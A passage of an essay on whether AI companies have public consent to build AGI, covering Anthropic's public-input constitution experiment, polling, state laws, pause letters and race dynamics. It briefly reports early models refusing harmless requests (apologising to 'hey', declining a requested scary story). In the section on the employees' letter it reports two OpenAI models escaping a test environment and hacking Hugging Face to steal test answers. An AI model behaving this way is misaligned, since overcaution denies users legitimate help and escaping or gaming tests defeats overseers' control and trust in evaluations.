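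On these tests, rules written by ordinary people did not ruin the product, which answers one practical objection to public input. But the experiment also showed how much the result depends on the company's engineers. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology, and Anthropic had to change the weight it gave to harmlessness data. It also trained both models on the same prompts, which it later called a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts. Anthropic doubted that its researchers could have trained the models without close help from the method's original developers.

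### What reached Claude

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) hoped that AI companies would build such processes into their main models. In a December 2023 policy memo, Anthropic itself wrote that a few developers were setting the values of AI "with little opportunity for the public to weigh in".

The publicly written constitution directly contributed one principle to Claude. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, which describes the models Anthropic released in March 2024, reports that the company added an instruction to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of Claude's other principles were ones Anthropic had published in May 2023. Participants had no vote on which of their ideas Anthropic would give Claude.

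Anthropic had good reasons to be selective. One of the public's principles favoured the "least scary" reply, and the model trained on it refused to tell a scary story when a user asked for one. A company would be foolish to put every such rule into a product after a single trial with 1,002 Americans. But if the company can adopt one principle out of 75 and leave out the rest, the public has influence only where the company already agrees.

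In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of principles with a long document that explains its reasons to Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits five Anthropic employees by name as authors, along with "several Claude models" and other contributors. Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, wrote most of it. The acknowledgements thank 16 outside commenters, including the philosopher Will MacAskill, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and a Catholic bishop, Paul Tighe. In its announcement, Anthropic said it would probably consult experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on future versions. The announcement did not mention a vote or survey of the public.

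Consulting experts gave the public less input than the 2023 experiment did. Anthropic invited the experts to comment, and nobody outside the company chose them to represent anyone. Expert advice may well still produce a better document than a poll would, particularly on the nature of ethics and Claude's possible moral status.

Under the constitution, when Claude's users, its business customers and Anthropic disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes "get the final say", subject to outside constraints such as government regulation. Lawfare describes an AI constitution as both a published statement of values and a working control mechanism. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* adds that Claude's is neither a binding statement of Anthropic's beliefs nor a source of legal liability. Both descriptions are right, because the constitution shapes what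 Claude does but gives the public no means of holding Anthropic to it.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, goes further and argues that the document's thoroughness "forecloses the space for democratic contestation". This seems overstated, since people can dispute a published rule more easily than a secret one, and a legislature can override either. The essay is more persuasive on military uses of AI. It credits Anthropic with resisting the US government more forcefully than any other major AI company has resisted any government, but says that whether AI picks bombing targets should not depend on one chief executive's courage.

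Askell and colleagues concede that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. They defend Anthropic's participation as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. The bet may be sound for a single company, because its withdrawal would not stop the others. But it does not settle whether the public should restrain all of them at once, a choice only a public authority could make.

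### "No one. Honestly, no one"

When Anderson Cooper of CBS's *60 Minutes* asked Amodei in 2025, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?", Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." He gave this as a reason to regulate AI.

The public seems to agree with him. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. This was the lowest figure for any institution listed, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Most respondents (71%) wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. When asked to pick the three best ways to make AI serve humanity, 47% chose legal liability for AI companies and 27% chose slowing development for safety.

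The survey came closer than the 2023 experiment to addressing the decision to build, because respondents could choose slowing down as an answer. It was still public input, and Anthropic presented it partly as a way for companies to meet people's hopes and concerns. But the company also wrote that the direction of AI "should not be set only by the companies building it" and pointed to its proposal that governments be able to block or recall dangerous deployments.

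In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, though he opposes a general pause. He gave details in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

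The power to block training matters more for consent than the other measures because it lets a government prevent a system from being built, while a recall comes only after the company has built it. If Congress passed such a law, elected representatives would have real power to refuse at least some steps towards AGI. But development would still go ahead unless officials objected, and people outside the United States would have no vote on those officials.

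David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means companies bending regulation to their advantage. The suspicion is reasonable, because large developers can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than new rivals can, and a waiting period that applies to everyone could help the leading companies stay ahead. But the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs, which is an odd thing for a company to want if it seeks only protection from competitors. Sacks's objection is a good reason for legislators to write the rules themselves instead of copying Amodei's draft. It does not support leaving the decisions to the companies, which would be even freer to serve themselves without a law.

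### Who controls Anthropic

Until a law of that kind exists, the people who control the company make the decisions. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and that month Fortune described how control is divided in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders, including Amodei, have 50.1% of the vote through a single special share held by a company they own.

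The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing this vote. Their control lapses only when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Members of the public who buy shares will have almost no say.

The structure has a plausible safety rationale. Shareholders who want quick profits could not force Anthropic to release a dangerous model, and trustees without stock have less reason to put money first. But the structure also shields Anthropic from the public, which elects neither the trustees nor the founders and cannot remove them. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended, so this check on the founders is not necessarily permanent.

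## The charge that a few companies decide for everyone, and the replies

The public cannot remove OpenAI's directors or Anthropic's founders, and campaigners have objected to this kind of power since the early months of ChatGPT. The best-known objection is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories asked whether humans should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace them, and wrote that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not.

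The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" proposed a remedy that gave the public less power than its complaint implied. Labs and independent experts would spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, and nobody would ask the public whether the work should resume. A government moratorium would have been a binding public decision, but the letter proposed it only as a fallback. More than 30,000 people signed, and no pause followed. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian six months later that many executives privately wanted a pause but felt trapped by competition.

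The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, gives the public a larger role. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". According to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), they include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

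Public buy-in comes close to consent, because the ban would stay in place until the public agreed. But the Statement doesn't define the term, so it could mean a majority in one country's polls, a vote in every legislature, or something else. The ban would cover only superintelligence, so a company could still build AI somewhat smarter than humans, which meets OpenAI's definition of AGI.

In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, who advised President Biden on domestic policy, apply the objection to AGI itself. They call it "self-evidently undemocratic" to let a few companies pursue something so transformative on their own, and they want the public to decide whether to build AGI before discussing guardrails. They welcome experiments in democratic input but point out that whoever invites the input still controls the agenda.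 They do not ask for a ban. If voters chose AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want strong public oversight and a well-funded public developer working alongside the private ones.

They also worry that if AGI is better than people at governing, officials will be tempted to hand it one task after another, until it sets society's priorities as well as carrying them out. A vote would not remove this worry.

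Truthdig's 2026 essay *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* also accuses the companies of bad faith, because they promise that democracy will flourish once superintelligence exists but refuse the public any say in whether to build it. The essay overstates its case when it claims that the companies have never asked for people's opinions, since both ran experiments to collect them. But those experiments were about how chatbots should behave, not whether to build superintelligence, so they don't answer the accusation.

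### Risk without permission

A second charge concerns danger rather than power. A Truthdig essay compares AI companies to a fertiliser company in Toronto that announces its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would step in at once, yet AI executives say comparable things about their own products and carry on. According to the essay, Amodei puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 25%, but in 2025 he gave that figure for things going really, really badly, which covers more than extinction. Few industries would survive admitting even that broader risk.

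Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, makes the same point by comparing AI to a bridge in a comment quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). He describes experts as divided between those who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and those who see a chance above 90%. If engineers disagreed in this way about a bridge, he writes, it would be closed immediately. Even a 2% chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to 160 million deaths.

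People do impose risks on one another without asking. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and society accepts this because the risk to each person is small, most people benefit from cars, the law limits how people drive, and insurers compensate victims. Of these reasons, only the shared benefit also applies to AGI, and the companies rely on it heavily in their arguments. An extinction risk of several per cent is not small, nobody could compensate the victims, and there are few laws on AI so far.

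AI companies can argue that holding back is dangerous too, since people will die of diseases that AGI might have cured. That may be a good argument for building AGI, but it does not explain why the people who stand to profit should decide whether the cures are worth the danger.

None of this will persuade someone who thinks the risk is negligible, but executives who publicly call the risk serious cannot reject it for that reason.

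### Using AI as a form of consent

One reply is that people have already agreed by using the products. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months of its launch, and nobody forced them to use it. Their use is good evidence that people find chatbots worth having.

Use of AI is poor evidence of consent to AGI. Many people use AI because an employer expects it or because they fear falling behind colleagues who do. Few of them know much about what the companies plan to build next, and wanting help with a spreadsheet does not mean agreeing to a system that surpasses humans at almost everything. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) notes that some people who use AI also worry about it.

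Refusing to use the products also doesn't let anyone opt out of the risk from AGI. A person who gives up ChatGPT faces the same risk as someone who uses it all day or someone who has never heard of it. A mass boycott, which Truthdig calls for, might slow the companies by cutting their income, but it would take coordination on a huge scale.

### What people tell pollsters

Pollsters have asked Americans more directly. The most detailed poll comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The survey firm Bryson Gillette ran the poll and describes its method in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm interviewed 2,000 US adults online in September and October 2025. Before answering, respondents read that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, that supporters expect enormous benefits, and that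 critics warn of extreme risks.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

Tegmark used the second figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", and Hardin quotes him. The 95% includes everyone who did not pick the fastest option, including people with no clear view. Bryson Gillette counted 16% as content for superhuman AI to go ahead under current conditions, either through normal business or as fast as possible.

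The 64% also combines two different positions. Only 30% of respondents said "never", and the rest of the 64% would accept superhuman AI once it was safe. Among respondents, 67% thought that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to build it, and 66% thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to. These answers fit the Statement's conditional ban fairly well, but not Truthdig's prediction that voters would probably end the whole enterprise.

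Most other polls measure concern. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey of US adults from that February, in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. The remaining 16% were mostly unsure. People could answer "too quickly" because they want AGI in 20 years instead of five, or because they dislike chatbots in schools and have never thought about AGI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

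A later poll asked more directly about the decision to build. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered US voters in September 2026 about AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", and 58% opposed companies building it. Some of those opposed might accept a government or international project instead.

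All these respondents were American, and Americans are about 4% of the world's population. AGI would affect the other 96% too, and they may want it more or less than Americans do. Consent also requires information and the power to refuse, and a few minutes with a questionnaire cannot give people either. So although the polls make it very hard to claim that the public has agreed to AGI, they do not establish that the public has refused it.

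### Elected governments and their silence

Defenders of the companies can say that democracies are already able to refuse AGI, because a legislature could forbid it, as the United States forbids private companies to build nuclear weapons. If it has not done so, the companies are doing lawful work under elected governments, like any other business. On this view, Lazar and Pascal are wrong to write "self-evidently", because democracies do not normally require a vote before a company invents something.

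In 2026 the US government showed that it can restrict AI companies. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models suspended for several weeks under export controls and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The companies complied, but officials acted with few published rules and little transparency, and they restricted access to finished models, not the building of new ones.

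Legislators have done less. Mousicos writes that Congress had passed no AI law by the end of October 2026. The main laws aimed at frontier developers come from the states, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes the two best known. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

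Neither law authorises or forbids AGI. A developer needs no licence to train a more powerful model and only has to disclose how it manages the danger and report when something goes wrong. A legislature can require such reports without endorsing everything the companies might build, although one could read the laws as tacit permission, since the legislators knew what the companies were attempting and chose only to regulate it.

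The two laws are more useful as preparation for a decision, because disclosure can give the public and policymakers some of the information they need. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, argues in a statement quoted by thezvi that democratic decisions about the pace of AI are impossible without that information.

The journalist Derek Thompson asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, why private firms should build AI for profit if it resembles nuclear weapons. Clark replied that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society has to work out how to govern such factories. This is a reasonable description of AI, but it assumes that the factory will exist. A government that found a factory making nuclear weapons would probably close it before considering its other products.

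### Steam engines and cloning

SV Angel's *Build AI for a Better Future*, an open letter in favour of building and using AI widely, compares AI's likely impact to that of the printing press, the combustion engine and the internet. If society let inventors introduce those technologies without a vote, as it did with electricity, it seems odd to demand one for AI.

The New Atlantis offers a thought experiment about why a ballot might have failed. In 1712, Thomas Newcomen's steam engine has just pumped out a flooded coal mine, and he proposes a summit to decide the engine's future. Queen Anne, Louis XIV and Peter the Great attend, along with a representative sample of serfs and peasants. None of them could have foreseen the industrial revolution, let alone agreed on how to manage it.

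The example is a good one, but it supports the critics at least as much as the companies. If a public vote on AGI is worthless because people can't foresee what AGI will do, then any claim that the public has agreed to it is worthless for the same reason.

The comparison with the steam engine also fails because AI companies have warned that their technology might kill everyone, while Newcomen gave no such warning about his engine. The companies have stated both their goal and their fears in advance, so the public can deliberate about them. Voters can say what chance of disaster they would accept without knowing how to train a neural network.

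Some technologies did face restrictions before they caused a catastrophe. The pause letter cites human cloning, changes to the human germline and certain research that makes viruses more dangerous. In 1967 governments agreed by treaty not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Governments set these limits, and in some cases scientists restrained themselves. No limit came from a referendum, so they are precedents for authorisation by law and not for a popular vote. They were also easier to agree on, because few companies expected to earn billions from human cloning and no country feared that a rival would use it to gain an economic lead.

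### "Somebody else will build it"

The companies' most practical reply is that they face competition, and this reasoning underlies Anthropic's bet on staying at the frontier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose two labs each choose whether to slow down or race. If one slows down, the other can win the market by racing. If one races, the other would lose the market by slowing down, and nobody would be safer. So each lab races whatever it expects the other to do, even if both would prefer that both slow down.

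This gives no reason to think the public agrees. It does suggest that a rule binding every lab would help them all, and many people inside the labs have drawn that conclusion. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it.

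The letter followed an incident in which, Nolan reports, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Altman said on a podcast afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", Axios reports.

The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. thezvi praises this restraint for attracting more signatures, while Soares complains in the same post that it plays down the danger. The signatories made up only about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, by one count based on LinkedIn figures. Still, a company can't easily insist that nobody can coordinate a slowdown while endorsing a request to build the means for one.

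An American law would not bind Chinese labs, and a slowdown that only one side observed might just change who builds AGI first. The experts Nolan cites suggest something like nuclear arms control, in which each side verifies that the other is complying, though that may prove impossible. But American voters do not seem to regard the race with China as a reason to hurry. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters in which eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

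### Who elected the campaigners?

One reply is that the same charge applies to activists who want a halt. Nobody elected the Future of Life Institute, and a halt would bind everyone, including patients hoping for new treatments and people in poor countries who might gain most from cheap expertise.

However, campaigners who want a law have to persuade a legislature, and if they fail, no law is passed. An AI company can train its next model without persuading anyone outside the company except its investors. The campaigners' lack of a mandate would matter if they could impose a halt themselves, but they cannot.

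Some activists go beyond lobbying. Stop AI describes itself as a non-violent civil resistance organisation that wants a permanent ban on AGI and uses protest to raise public awareness. Protest is still an attempt to persuade, but physically blocking lawful work is harder to defend on democratic grounds. Activists who used sabotage or violence would be a small group forcing its answer on everyone else, which is what they accuse the companies of being.

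The campaigners' own argument has a gap, because the Statement's signatories want strong public buy-in before anyone lifts the ban but do not ask for it before a government imposes one. They could reply that a surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate but not to refrain from operating. That analogy fits a temporary halt, which leaves the public free to choose AGI later, better than it fits Stop AI's permanent ban, which would decide the matter for people not yet born.

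A halt also needs enforcement, and thezvi notes that some opponents see "international tyranny" in any attempt to prepare for a halt. They are overreacting to a request for better tools, but a worldwide ban would need inspectors with real powers. Although a democracy's legislature could vote to authorise them, under a treaty many of the people they policed would live in countries where nobody can vote the government out.
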